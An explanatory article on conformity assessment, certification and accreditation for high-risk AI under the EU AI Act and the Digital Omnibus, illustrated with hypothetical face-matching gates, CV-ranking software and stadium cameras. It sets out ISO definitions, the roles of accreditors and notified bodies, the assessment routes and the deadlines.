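# Conformity assessment and third-party certification of high-risk AI

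## What conformity assessment, certification, accreditation and audit are

Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a product, a service, an organisation or a person's skills meet stated requirements. It can take the form of a laboratory test, an inspection, a certificate from an outside body or a declaration signed by the maker. Lifts, toys and pacemakers all go through some form of conformity assessment before they reach users. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, extends the process to high-risk AI systems. These include systems for uses the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring or border control, and systems on which the safety of a regulated product depends.

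People disagree about how well conformity assessment will work for high-risk AI. Some want accredited independent bodies to check these systems, while others would leave most of the checking to the company that built them. Still others object to settling questions about rights through technical standards, or think that a single check before sale is of little use for software that keeps changing. The debate is hard to follow without definitions, because people on every side use "audit", "certification" and "accreditation" loosely, although the words refer to different acts by different people.

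*Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), provides the standard definitions. It defines conformity assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled" and notes that the result can be negative. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates or let anyone use its logo in connection with them. An "ISO-certified" company is one that another body has certified against an ISO standard.

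A hypothetical example helps explain these terms. A company in Hamburg builds an airport gate that photographs each traveller and opens if its software matches the picture to a stored photograph. An airport in Lyon is considering buying twenty of these gates, and an airport in Seoul may buy some later.

### From requirement to certificate

The chain starts with a specified requirement, which ISO defines as a "need or expectation that is stated". It can be general or detailed. "The gate shall be accurate" would qualify, but two competent people could test the same gate against it and disagree about whether it passed. A more detailed requirement might set two limits: the gate may let through at most one impostor in 10,000 attempts, and may turn away at most two genuine travellers in 100. The people further along the chain check whether the gate meets these limits. It is not their job to ask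 whether whoever set the limits chose the right ones.

Requirements are usually part of a scheme, a set of rules that describes what to assess, identifies the requirements and sets out the method. A public authority, a trade association or the certification body itself may own the scheme.

Conformity assessment is classified by who carries it out. If the Hamburg company tests its own gate, that is a first-party activity, even if it hires a consultant who works under its control. If the Lyon airport sends its own engineers, that is a second-party activity, since the airport has a user's interest in the result. A third party must be independent of the provider and have no user interest. ISO therefore classes consumer organisations, and even regulators who enforce consumer protection law, as second parties, however independent of the provider they are.

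The company now sends a gate to an outside laboratory for testing, which in the ISO vocabulary means determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. The laboratory stages attempts by impostors and by genuine travellers, counts the errors and writes a report. If no impostor got through in 30,000 independent attempts, the laboratory could conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in 10,000. The person who signs the report vouches that the laboratory followed the stated procedure on this gate, running this version of the software, and obtained these figures. The signature does not cover later versions of the software or conditions the laboratory did not test, such as the evening light in the Lyon terminal. The report can include an opinion on whether the gate meets the requirement, but it does not have to.

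Inspection leaves more room for judgement. An inspector examines an object and determines whether it conforms to detailed requirements or, using professional judgement, to general ones. After the gates are installed, an inspector might visit Lyon, look at the height of the cameras and the desk for travellers the gates reject, and decide whether the installation is suitable. That decision applies to the installation as the inspector saw it on the day of the visit.

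A certificate needs three further steps. Someone at the certification body reviews whether the evidence is suitable and adequate. Someone then decides whether it demonstrates that the gate meets the requirements. If it does, the body issues a statement saying so, which ISO calls an attestation. An attestation by a third party is a certification, and one by the company itself is a declaration. There is no specific word for an attestation by a second party. *What is certification?* (2021), from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), still quotes an earlier definition that limits certification to products, processes, systems and persons. The 2020 definition covers any object of conformity assessment, and ISO's examples include data, designs and claims. A certifier could therefore, in principle, certify a set of training photographs separately from the gate that uses them.

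By signing, the certifier attests that the evidence on the date of the decision showed that this type of gate met the scheme's requirements. The certificate does not cover whether Lyon should match faces at all, and ISO adds that such an assurance does not by itself give anyone a contractual or other legal guarantee. The certifier has to repeat some of the checks at intervals to keep the certificate valid, which the vocabulary calls surveillance, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the gate stops meeting the requirements.

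### Accreditation

Accreditation is a third party's attestation that a laboratory, inspection body or certifier is competent and impartial, and works consistently, in specific conformity assessment activities. It is needed because anyone can issue a certificate, and the Lyon airport has no easy way to tell a competent certifier from a bad one. In Germany, DAkkS grants accreditation. Its assessors examine the laboratory and the certifier but do not assess the gate, so the phrase "accredited product", which is common in brochures, misuses the term.

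The accreditor works from a family of standards, one for each sort of body, and a further standard applies to the accreditor itself.

| Standard | Who must meet it | What it demands | In the case of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Competent staff, valid methods, suitable equipment and impartial, reliable results | The laboratory that stages the impostor attempts |
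| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Competent, impartial inspectors who judge like cases alike | The inspector who visits Lyon |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Impartial evaluation under a defined scheme, and a decision by someone who did not carry out the evaluation | The certifier of the gate |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Competent audit teams, impartial decisions and repeat audits while the certificate lasts | The certifier of the Hamburg company's quality procedures |
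| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Competent, impartial assessment and continued monitoring of the bodies above | DAkkS |

None of the five contains a limit on impostors or any other figure about faces. They govern how an organisation checks, and the scheme has to specify what it checks for. An accredited certifier will apply the scheme competently, but the scheme itself may be vague. Similarly, when DAkkS signs an accreditation certificate, it vouches for the laboratory's general ability to do certain tests properly, but not that it did them properly on the Hamburg gate.

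### One accreditation body in each country

ISO notes that an accreditation body's authority can come from the state, contracts, scheme owners or market acceptance. In the EU it comes from the state. *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008) requires each member state to appoint a single national accreditation body, or to use another state's if having its own would not make economic sense. The regulation is part of what EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, describes as a framework of harmonised rules for making products available on the EU market.

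The European Union gave its reasons in the preamble. Before 2008 there were no common rules, and some countries accredited more rigorously than others. Competition among accreditors would have made this worse, since it could turn accreditation into a commercial business, which the preamble calls incompatible with accreditors' role as "the last level of control in the conformity assessment chain". Certifiers able to choose their accreditor would have had an incentive to pick the least rigorous one. The Union also wanted to limit costs, so one accreditation certificate was to be enough for the whole Union, where certifiers might otherwise have had to pay for several.

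Under the European Union's regulation, the national accreditation body works on a not-for-profit basis, though it may charge fees, and exercises public authority even where it is legally a private company. It may not sell testing, certification or consultancy, or own shares in a body that does. The people who carry out an assessment may not also decide on the accreditation. The national body must keep monitoring the bodies it has accredited, and must restrict, suspend or withdraw a certificate when one of them is no longer competent or seriously breaches its obligations.

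A drawback of this monopoly is that a laboratory with a slow or ill-equipped national accreditor cannot easily go elsewhere. The regulation partly addresses this. The Hamburg laboratory must normally apply to DAkkS, but it could apply in another member state if DAkkS did not accredit testing of face-matching software or had not yet passed peer evaluation for that activity. This exception may matter a good deal for new technologies, because national bodies are unlikely to all develop expertise at the same speed.

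An EU member state selecting conformity assessment bodies to carry out an EU law (the "notified bodies" of EU product legislation) may assess them without accreditation, but it must then send the Commission and the other member states documentary evidence of their competence. The preamble calls accreditation the preferred means but does not require it.

The Commission plans to fold the regulation into a new European Product Act. In May it still expected to publish a draft in the third quarter of 2026, according to European Accreditation's *Highlights of the 60th General Assembly* (2026). On 5 October the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and inspection companies, still described the reform as upcoming. It wants the reform to create an EU agency for product compliance, arguing that member states share most of their product rules but still differ considerably in how they apply and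 enforce them.

### The written scope

An accreditor declares a body competent only for specific activities, and the list of those activities is the scope of the accreditation. Even if the Hamburg laboratory had been accredited for years to test the electrical safety of gates, that would not be evidence that it can measure how often a gate admits impostors. DAkkS would have to assess it separately for that work.

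Scopes can be very specific, and they limit accreditors too. When a Vietnamese accreditor joined the international recognition arrangement in December 2025, its recognition covered two main scopes (product certification and management-system certification), with sub-scopes by supporting standard and further sub-scopes for quality, environmental and food safety management (IAF, 2025). The Japanese accreditor IAJapan is recognised for calibration, testing, the production of reference materials and product certification, but not for management-system certification.

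Buyers should check the scope of a certifier's accreditation before relying on its logo. A certifier can hold a genuine accreditation and issue an honest certificate in a field the accreditation does not cover, in which case no accreditor backs the certificate. The accreditors' world body recommends a clause to regulators and purchasers that closes this gap by asking for accreditation "for the relevant standard and scope".

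### Peer evaluation and recognition abroad

DAkkS is itself checked by other accreditors. The European Union's regulation requires every national accreditation body to undergo regular peer evaluation, organised by the European co-operation for Accreditation, a single association that had 47 members in June 2026 according to European Accreditation's *EA Report to Global ACI and REGIONS June 2026* (2026). A team from other countries' accreditors evaluates whether DAkkS meets the regulation's requirements, using the accreditors' own standard. Once DAkkS has passed, national authorities throughout the EU must accept its accreditation certificates as equivalent to those of their own accreditor, and must also accept the reports and certificates of the bodies it has accredited. A French authority therefore cannot reject the Hamburg laboratory's report merely because no French accreditor has assessed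 the laboratory.

The accreditors at the top of the chain thus evaluate one another. Those whose staff evaluate DAkkS this year may be evaluated by DAkkS staff a few years later, which gives both sides some reason to be lenient. EU law adds some outside oversight. The association must publish the outcome of each evaluation, member states must monitor their own accreditor, and the Commission oversees the rules. Industry, consumer groups and other interested parties may take part in supervising the system as a whole, but not in any individual evaluation. The association lists improving the peer evaluation system as a high priority in its strategy to 2030.

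Outside Europe the same idea works through voluntary agreements. Until the end of 2025 there were two world associations, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) for laboratories and inspection bodies and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) for certifiers. A single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), replaced both on 1 January 2026, according to its launch statement, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026). Global ACI told regulators in a letter hosted by the Australian accreditor NATA, *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), that ILAC and IAF stopped operating on that date but continue to exist formally, chiefly to protect their marks. Accreditors and certifiers may keep using the old marks until an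 expected end date of 1 January 2029.

Accreditors that pass a peer evaluation can sign Global ACI's recognition arrangement, and signatories treat one another's accredited results as technically equivalent. Many accreditors first join a regional group, and Global ACI has these groups evaluated as well. Membership of a group does not guarantee recognition. In APAC, the group for Asia and the Pacific, 63 of the 70 members have signed the group's arrangement, and signatories do not recognise accreditations from members that have not passed an evaluation or are suspended. In an example from the Swiss Accreditation Service, similar to what the Hamburg company hopes for, South Korea or the United States can accept a Swiss test report without further testing.

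Recognition follows only where a country's law refers to the arrangement or where the parties to a voluntary scheme have agreed on it by contract (DAkkS, 2026). UKAS, the British accreditor, sums up the aim less accurately as "Accredited once, accepted everywhere". If Korean law contained no such reference, the Korean authorities could think highly of the German report and still order their own test. The arrangement covers the quality of the checking and leaves each country free to set its own requirements, so if Korea allowed only one impostor in 100,000, its authorities could accept every figure in the report and still reject the gate.

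In the spring of 2026, Germany had not yet decided whether to join Global ACI. DAkkS had sent a letter of intent in December 2025 but attended the April meeting in Prague only as an observer, and the decision lay with the federal economics ministry. The European accreditors wanted the new body's constitution to say that national law takes precedence over Global ACI's requirements and that Global ACI must not enter into market competition. European Accreditation reported in May that a revised text met both points, and Global ACI scheduled a vote on it for 18 June. Meanwhile, non-members that had sent a letter of intent could keep using the old logos. None of this affected the Hamburg company's sales within Europe, because recognition there rests on EU law.

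### Certifying a product and certifying a management system

Suppose the Hamburg company's brochure carries a second certificate, for its quality management system under ISO 9001. A management system is the set of documented procedures by which an organisation runs part of its work, here the design, testing, release and repair of gates. The certifier's auditors visited the company, read the procedures, interviewed staff and checked records to see whether people follow them. They did not have to measure how well a gate matches faces, so the certificate is not evidence of its accuracy. A company could set a target of letting through one impostor in 100, document that target, meet it every time and still be certified.

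The second certificate is still useful. The product certificate covers a type of gate at a certain date, so it provides no evidence that the company will catch a faulty software update before releasing it. An audit of the company's procedures provides some, because an orderly company is more likely to catch one. Lyon would do well to ask for both certificates and not mistake one for the other. That mistake is easy to make because, as the IAF's explainer notes, certification is most often associated with ISO 9001 and the environmental standard ISO 14001, which are both standards for management systems.

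Product certification and management system certification are also easy to confuse in AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems, and APAC (2026) already lists such systems among the fields in which its members work. "Certified AI" in a brochure might therefore refer to the product or to the management system of the firm that made it. The certifier's accreditation usually shows which, because product certifiers are accredited under ISO/IEC 17065 and management system certifiers under ISO/IEC 17021-1.

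### Audit

ISO defines an audit as a process of obtaining relevant information about an object and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the object fulfils specified requirements. According to a note to the definition, the requirements are set before the audit so that the auditor knows which information is relevant. The most familiar audits are of management systems, but products, processes and services can also be audited. First, second and third parties can carry out audits. An accreditor's examination of a laboratory is also an audit, although practitioners call it an "assessment".

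In this vocabulary, an audit is one conformity assessment technique, alongside testing and inspection. It produces findings, which are followed by review, decision and attestation, although an audit that a company commissions for its own managers may end with the findings.

The term "AI audit" has a much looser use. If university researchers stood beside the Lyon gates for a month, recorded whom the gates turned away, and reported that travellers over seventy failed three times as often as travellers in their thirties, most people would call this an audit. The airport might learn more from it than from the certificate. But nobody would have stated beforehand how large a difference between age groups was acceptable, so the gates could neither pass nor fail, and there would be nothing to certify. Many AI audits are open-ended in this way, whether academics carry them out uninvited or consultants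 do so for a fee.

This looseness lets researchers find harms that nobody thought to write a requirement about. A certifier who assessed only the two error rates in the scheme would have missed the harm to older travellers. But when the company is paying, it and its consultant can agree on what to examine, and without a pass mark the published summary can make almost any result sound respectable. An accreditor cannot easily vouch for the consultant either, because accreditation attests competence in a specific activity and nobody has specified one here. To turn the researchers' count into a conformity assessment, somebody would have to state the largest acceptable gap between age groups, and the procedure for measuring it, before the next count began.

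## How the European Union's procedure for high-risk AI works

Under the AI Act, a provider may not sell a high-risk AI system in the European Union, or put it into service there, until the system has gone through a conformity assessment. Providers carry out the assessment themselves for most high-risk uses. Some biometric systems and some regulated products must instead be assessed by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated for the task.

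In the summer of 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties on high-risk systems and changed both the route for regulated products and how member states designate notified bodies. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the text of the Act with each change marked.

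Two hypothetical products show how much depends on the assessment route. A company in Milan sells software that reads job applications and ranks the applicants for a recruiter. A company in Tallinn sells cameras and software that compare the faces of people entering a football stadium with photographs of fans the club has banned. (The example assumes that the club may do this, which is largely a matter for data protection law.) Both products are high-risk and must meet the same requirements.

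### The requirements

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set requirements for the system, and Article 17 sets requirements for the provider's quality management system. The table's entries for the two products are examples of what might come up, except for the camera entries under Articles 12 and 14, which are legal requirements for remote face identification.

| Article | What the provider must do | CV-ranking software | Stadium cameras |
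|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test against metrics and thresholds fixed beforehand | Good applicants with unusual careers get low scores | Stewards stop the wrong person |
| 10, data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for bias in it | Past hiring decisions favoured men | The training photographs include few older people |
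| 11, technical documentation | Describe the system well enough for an authority or notified body to assess it | Ranking method, training data, test results | Matching method, training data, test results |
| 12, logs | Build in automatic recording of events | Records that let someone trace a ranking | Times of use, the database searched, the images that led to a match, and who verified it |
| 13, information for deployers | Write instructions that give the system's accuracy and known limits | How well the ranking works for career changers | How error rates rise in poor light |
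| 14, human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | The recruiter can set the ranking aside | Two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each | An applicant hides text in a CV to raise the score | A fan wears a pattern that confuses the matching |
| 17, quality management | Keep written procedures for design, testing, data, changes, monitoring after sale and incident reports | Procedure for releasing a new ranking model | Procedure for releasing a new matching model |

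These articles set no numerical thresholds. Accuracy must be "appropriate", data "sufficiently representative" and the remaining risk "acceptable". The provider chooses the metrics and thresholds, fixes them before testing and declares the resulting accuracy in the instructions. In ISO's terms, the Act's requirements are general, so competent assessors could disagree about whether the Tallinn cameras pass. The Act leaves the detail to technical standards, so the delay in writing them has held up the whole procedure.

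Article 9 also requires the provider to deal only with risks that it can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. If the stadium cameras work as described but make some fans feel watched, the provider can do little about that through design, and an assessor has little to check. Deployers have some responsibility for such effects. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain systems listed in Annex III must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use and send the results to the market surveillance authority.

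Smaller companies may fill in a simplified documentation form, which notified bodies have to accept, and may scale their quality management system to their size. They still have to meet the same requirements in Articles 9 to 15 as other companies.

### Internal control: the CV-ranking software

Annex III lists eight areas of use. Article 43 prescribes internal control for seven of them, including education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The Milan company's software falls under employment, so the company assesses it without a notified body.

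The company might first ask whether its software is high-risk. A system in one of the eight areas can be exempt from that classification if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that only converted CVs into a common format might qualify. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and ranking applicants by their likely performance is profiling. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning, register the system in an EU database and give the documentation to authorities on request.

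Internal control has three steps, according to Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, an unofficial copy of the annex. The Milan company verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines its technical documentation to judge whether the software meets the requirements in the table. It then verifies that its design and development process and its plan for monitoring the software after sale match the documentation.

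If the answer is yes each time, the company draws up an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for compliance. After registering itself and the software in the EU database and affixing the CE marking, it can start selling. It must keep the declaration and the technical documentation for ten years. The software can go on sale without any outsider having examined that documentation, although an authority can later ask for it and require the company to demonstrate conformity.

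The Milan company could not use the notified-body procedure even if its customers wanted it to, because the Act says that providers in these seven areas "shall follow" internal control. It could pay a certifier to assess the software under a private scheme, but the certificate would have no status in this procedure. The Commission can extend all or part of the notified-body procedure to the seven areas, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

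### The conditional choice for biometric systems

The remaining area in Annex III, biometrics, includes remote identification, categorisation of people by their biometric data, and emotion recognition. The Tallinn cameras perform remote identification because they pick faces out of a crowd and compare them with a database without people's active involvement. The Hamburg airport gate compares one face with one stored photograph, which the Act defines separately as biometric verification.

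*Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition, lets biometric providers choose between internal control and a notified body only if they have applied harmonised standards to show that the system meets the requirements of Articles 8 to 15. Providers can instead apply common specifications, which are technical requirements that the Commission adopts when suitable standards are missing.

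The provider has to go to a notified body in four situations:

- Neither harmonised standards nor common specifications are available.
- The provider has not applied the harmonised standard, or has applied only part of it.
- Common specifications are available in place of missing standards, but the provider has not applied them.
- The Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal with a restriction. The notified body is then needed only for the restricted part.

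The provider may normally pick any notified body in any member state. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for an EU institution, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. If the Tallinn company sold its software to the police for searching recorded footage, a public authority would do the assessment. That would remove the commercial relationship between assessor and provider, but the authority would later have to supervise a system it had approved.

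### AI in products that already have their own rules

The third route is for AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one. Section A of Annex I lists the relevant product laws, including those on toys and medical devices. Such AI is high-risk only if the product law requires a third-party assessment of the product. The Digital Omnibus narrowed this group further. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A third-party assessment required only for reasons such as radio interference no longer makes a system high-risk.

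The manufacturer follows the procedure in the product law, and the AI requirements become part of that one assessment. Since July 2026 the assessment must also include the quality management system under Article 17. Some of the Annex VII rules on access to data and models, testing and follow-up audits also apply. If a system is both part of such a product and on the Annex III list, the product route takes precedence, so an emotion recognition system inside a medical device would normally follow the medical device rules.

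Not every system on this route goes to a notified body, although the test for whether a system is high-risk could suggest otherwise. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards throughout, and require a third party otherwise. The European Union states in recital 20 that manufacturers keep this option when they add a high-risk AI system. Under Article 43, they can use it only if they have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements in Articles 8 to 15.

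Under the same paragraph of Article 43, however, manufacturers need not choose a third party "only because the product includes a high-risk AI system". A manufacturer could cite this sentence to argue that it may assess itself even while the AI standards are missing. That is probably the weaker reading, because it would leave the earlier condition with no effect, but a manufacturer and an authority could easily disagree.

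Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, object to the product route as a whole. They argue that its risk classification does not adequately account for risks specific to AI, and they doubt that some of the borrowed procedures suit AI systems. The criticism has force, because legislators often had mechanical or electrical hazards in mind when they decided which products need a third party, so a product's classification may indicate little about the AI inside it. All four authors work for DAkkS, the German accreditor, which would probably get more work if more systems needed outside assessment, although they write in their own names.

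The AI Act has no conformity assessment procedure for some products. These products are covered by laws listed in Section B of Annex I, such as those on vehicles, which are to incorporate the AI requirements in their own way. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery into this group. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. It must also specify by 2 August 2027 where manufacturers of Section A products may skip parts of the AI Act because their product law already gives at least the same protection.

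### A notified body's assessment, step by step

If the Tallinn company needs a notified body, it follows the full procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*. Jacobs and colleagues describe this procedure as largely mirroring Module H1, one of the standard procedures (lettered A to H, with some variants) that most EU product laws draw on. Module H1 combines approval of the manufacturer's quality system with an examination of the product's design.

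The company starts by applying to a notified body for approval of its quality management system. It submits the written procedures, a list of the AI systems they cover and the technical documentation for each system. It also declares that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which stops it from applying to several at once and keeping the most favourable answer. A company that has been refused could still apply elsewhere, but notified bodies must tell one another about refusals, so the next one should know.

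The notified body decides whether the procedures satisfy Article 17 and gives the company its reasons. Approval, like an ISO 9001 certificate, is not evidence that the cameras recognise people correctly.

The company files a separate application for the body to assess the cameras' technical documentation. Where relevant, and as far as the task requires, the body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate. It could then count how many training photographs show people over seventy, or check whether the company tested the software on faces that were also in the training set.

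The notified body may ask for more evidence or further tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. Otherwise it need not run any, so a certificate can rest entirely on figures that the provider measured, as long as someone at the notified body has examined how the provider measured them. In the Hamburg example, by contrast, an independent laboratory stages its own impostor attempts and measures the results itself.

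The notified body may access the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways to verify conformity and found them insufficient. It must then make a reasoned request, even if it suspects a weakness that only the parameters would reveal, and the law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies. This restriction protects what may be the company's most valuable asset, but it also means that most assessments will probably rely on documents, data and the system's observed behaviour.

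If the cameras meet the requirements, the body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". It gives the conclusions of the examination, any conditions on the certificate's validity and the details needed to identify the system. If the cameras do not meet the requirements, the body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the training data is at fault, the refusal must explain what was wrong with it, and the company must retrain the system before applying again.

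Once the body has approved the quality management system, it begins surveillance. It audits the company periodically, at intervals the annex does not fix, and gives the company a report on each audit. It may visit the premises where the company designs and tests its systems, and it may retest certified systems during an audit. The company must tell the body about planned changes that could affect compliance or the system's purpose. The body then decides whether the change needs only a supplement to the certificate or is a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment.

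### Certificates and the CE marking

The European Commission's *Article 44* limits certificates to four years for systems listed in Annex III and five years for AI in regulated products. The provider can have a certificate extended repeatedly, up to the same limit each time, after a reassessment. The Tallinn company's certificate would therefore need renewing within four years. The Milan company has no certificate, and its declaration does not expire, but the company must keep it up to date.

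If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the fault in time. Providers can appeal. If a member state withdraws a notified body's designation, certificates that body properly issued stay valid for nine months, but only if the national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them.

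Both companies affix the CE marking. A system supplied digitally carries a digital marking, which users must be able to find easily through the interface, a machine-readable code or other electronic means. The stadium cameras carry the letters followed by the notified body's identification number, which the company must repeat in any advertising that mentions the CE marking. The CV-ranking software carries only the letters. Someone who knows the rule can tell from the number that a notified body took part, and can look up which one.

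A market surveillance authority may authorise the use of a particular system for a limited period before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. It may do so only if it concludes that the system meets the requirements. In an emergency, the police or civil protection services may start using a system and request authorisation afterwards. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system at once and discard the results. For AI in Section A products, the exceptions in the product laws apply instead.

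### How an organisation becomes a notified body

An organisation that wants to assess the Tallinn cameras applies to the notifying authority of the member state where it is established. It describes the assessment activities and the types of AI system for which it claims competence, and attaches an accreditation certificate or, if it has none, other evidence that it meets the requirements. The member state may have its national accreditation body assess the applicant.

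Under Article 31, a notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It may not be directly involved in designing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, though it may use assessed systems that its own operations need. It also may not offer consultancy that could compromise its judgement. It needs permanent access to staff who know the relevant types of AI, the data and the legal requirements. It may subcontract work if the provider agrees, but it remains fully responsible for the result and must have enough in-house expertise to evaluate the subcontractor's work.

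If the applicant qualifies, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states. *Notification*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes this as the official communication that the state has verified and designated the body. The Commission and the other states have two weeks to object if the body is accredited and two months if it is not, which gives applicants a reason to seek accreditation. If anyone objects, the Commission consults those involved and decides.

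The notification must specify what the body may assess, using the codes in the new Annex XIV. There are 22 of them, in three groups:

- Eleven AIP codes refer to the product laws in Section A of Annex I. They start at 0102, because the law under point 1 was the one on machinery.
- Three AIB codes stand for remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition.
- Eight AIH codes describe the technology, such as systems that process text, systems that process images and video, and generative AI. The last is for emerging technologies and includes AI agents.

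A body that assesses the Tallinn cameras would need the codes AIB 0201, for remote identification, and AIH 0204, for image and video processing. The technology codes let a state limit a body that has experience only with text or structured data to the systems it understands. However, the codes are broad. One code covers all generative AI, so it does not show whether a body's experience is with chatbots or image generators. CV-ranking and the other uses under internal control have no code because no notified body assesses them.

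Many organisations are already notified bodies under a product law, and the Digital Omnibus makes it easier for them to assess AI as well. Where the product law provides for it, they can submit one application and go through one assessment to be designated under both that law and the AI Act. They may also assess AI in the products they already cover before they are designated under the AI Act, if their existing notification shows that the authority has checked their independence, professional integrity, competence and staff against the AI Act's standards. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

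It is less clear how long they may work without one. According to recital 18, the interim power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, until late January 2028. But the duties for AI in regulated products do not start until August 2028, so on that reading the power would lapse about six months before anyone had to use it. Article 43, which is the binding text, sets a deadline for applying but does not provide for the power to end on that date. It therefore seems more likely that a body that applies in time may continue while the authority considers its application.

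The European Commission must publish an up-to-date list of designated bodies. Its NANDO database contains the lists and gives each body's identification number and tasks (European Commission, *Notified bodies*). The Tallinn company would look there for a body with the right codes. In October 2025, notified bodies in the medical device sector warned that a shortage of assessors could hinder the Act (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*).

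### When the AI Office is responsible

The Digital Omnibus has given the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, sole responsibility for supervising two categories of AI systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose AI model where the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the model and the system. Exceptions include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and certain systems of police and border authorities. The second category is AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines, or that themselves qualify as such a service.

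If one of these systems is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment, Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for the assessment. The Commission entrusts it to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the body does it badly. The provider applies to the Commission but pays the notified body directly.

Few systems are likely to meet all these conditions. Most uses in Annex III are assessed through internal control, and the exception for regulated products excludes most of the rest. A plausible case is a large developer that builds an emotion recognition product on its own general-purpose model. The change could be significant for that developer, because it would choose its own assessor under the ordinary procedure.

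### The new dates

Under the original Act, the high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The European Union explains in the preamble why it postponed the duties. The standards, common specifications and other guidance that providers need were late, as were the national authorities and the member states' arrangements for conformity assessment. Enforcing the duties on the original date would have raised compliance costs more than that date justified. Providers would have had to meet requirements such as "appropriate" accuracy without an agreed way to show that they had, and some providers of biometric systems might have needed a notified body before their member state was ready to designate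 one.

The postponement applies to the classification of systems, the requirements, and the duties of providers and deployers, but not to Article 43, which is in a different part of the Act. The procedures therefore already exist, but providers do not have to go through one before selling a system until the new dates.

A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date may go on selling identical units without an assessment until it makes a significant change to the design. For example, if the Milan company first sells its software in November 2027, it could sell the same version to other customers in 2029 without assessing it. This gives companies an incentive to release products shortly before the deadline. Software changes often, so many products will probably lose the exemption before long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August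 2030 in any case.

### Where the standards stand

The first European standard to support these rules is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC issued a draft on 30 October 2025 and adopted the final text on 12 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 in the Official Journal. Citation there gives a harmonised standard its legal effect.

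EN 18286 is not specific to any sector. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it sets requirements and gives guidance for setting up, running and maintaining a quality management system at organisations that provide AI systems. The law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* explains that the draft turned Article 17 into concrete controls for governance, documentation, the system's life cycle and evidence, which a company can implement and an auditor can check. An annex maps the standard's clauses to the provisions of the Act they support.

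The Milan company could use the standard in the first step of internal control, when it verifies its quality management system. The standard would not help it decide how accurate its rankings should be. EN 18286 belongs to a wider set of standards. The German electrotechnical association VDE notes that the set includes prEN 18285, a draft on conformity assessment itself. The Act requires the Commission to request standards for all the requirements on the system, from risk management to cybersecurity.

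Whether biometric providers can choose internal control depends on the standards they applied in showing that the system meets "the requirements set out in Section 2", which means Articles 8 to 15. Quality management falls outside this condition because it is in Article 17, which belongs to Section 3. The European Commission made the same distinction in its request to the standards organisations, where it described the presumption of conformity for high-risk systems as covering Articles 9 to 15.

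If the Tallinn company has applied all of the harmonised standard EN 18286 but nothing else, it should still need a notified body, because the standard gives no method for showing that the cameras identify people accurately or resist an attack. The company can use internal control only when it can apply cited standards, or common specifications, for the requirements on the system itself.

The Commission can adopt common specifications if, for example, the standards organisations miss their deadline or do not adequately address fundamental rights, and if it does not expect to cite suitable standards within a reasonable period. Either route could make the choice available before 2 December 2027. The Tallinn company would be unwise to count on this, because applying to a notified body requires finished documentation, tests and a working quality management system, which take time to prepare.

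## The case for certification by accredited independent bodies

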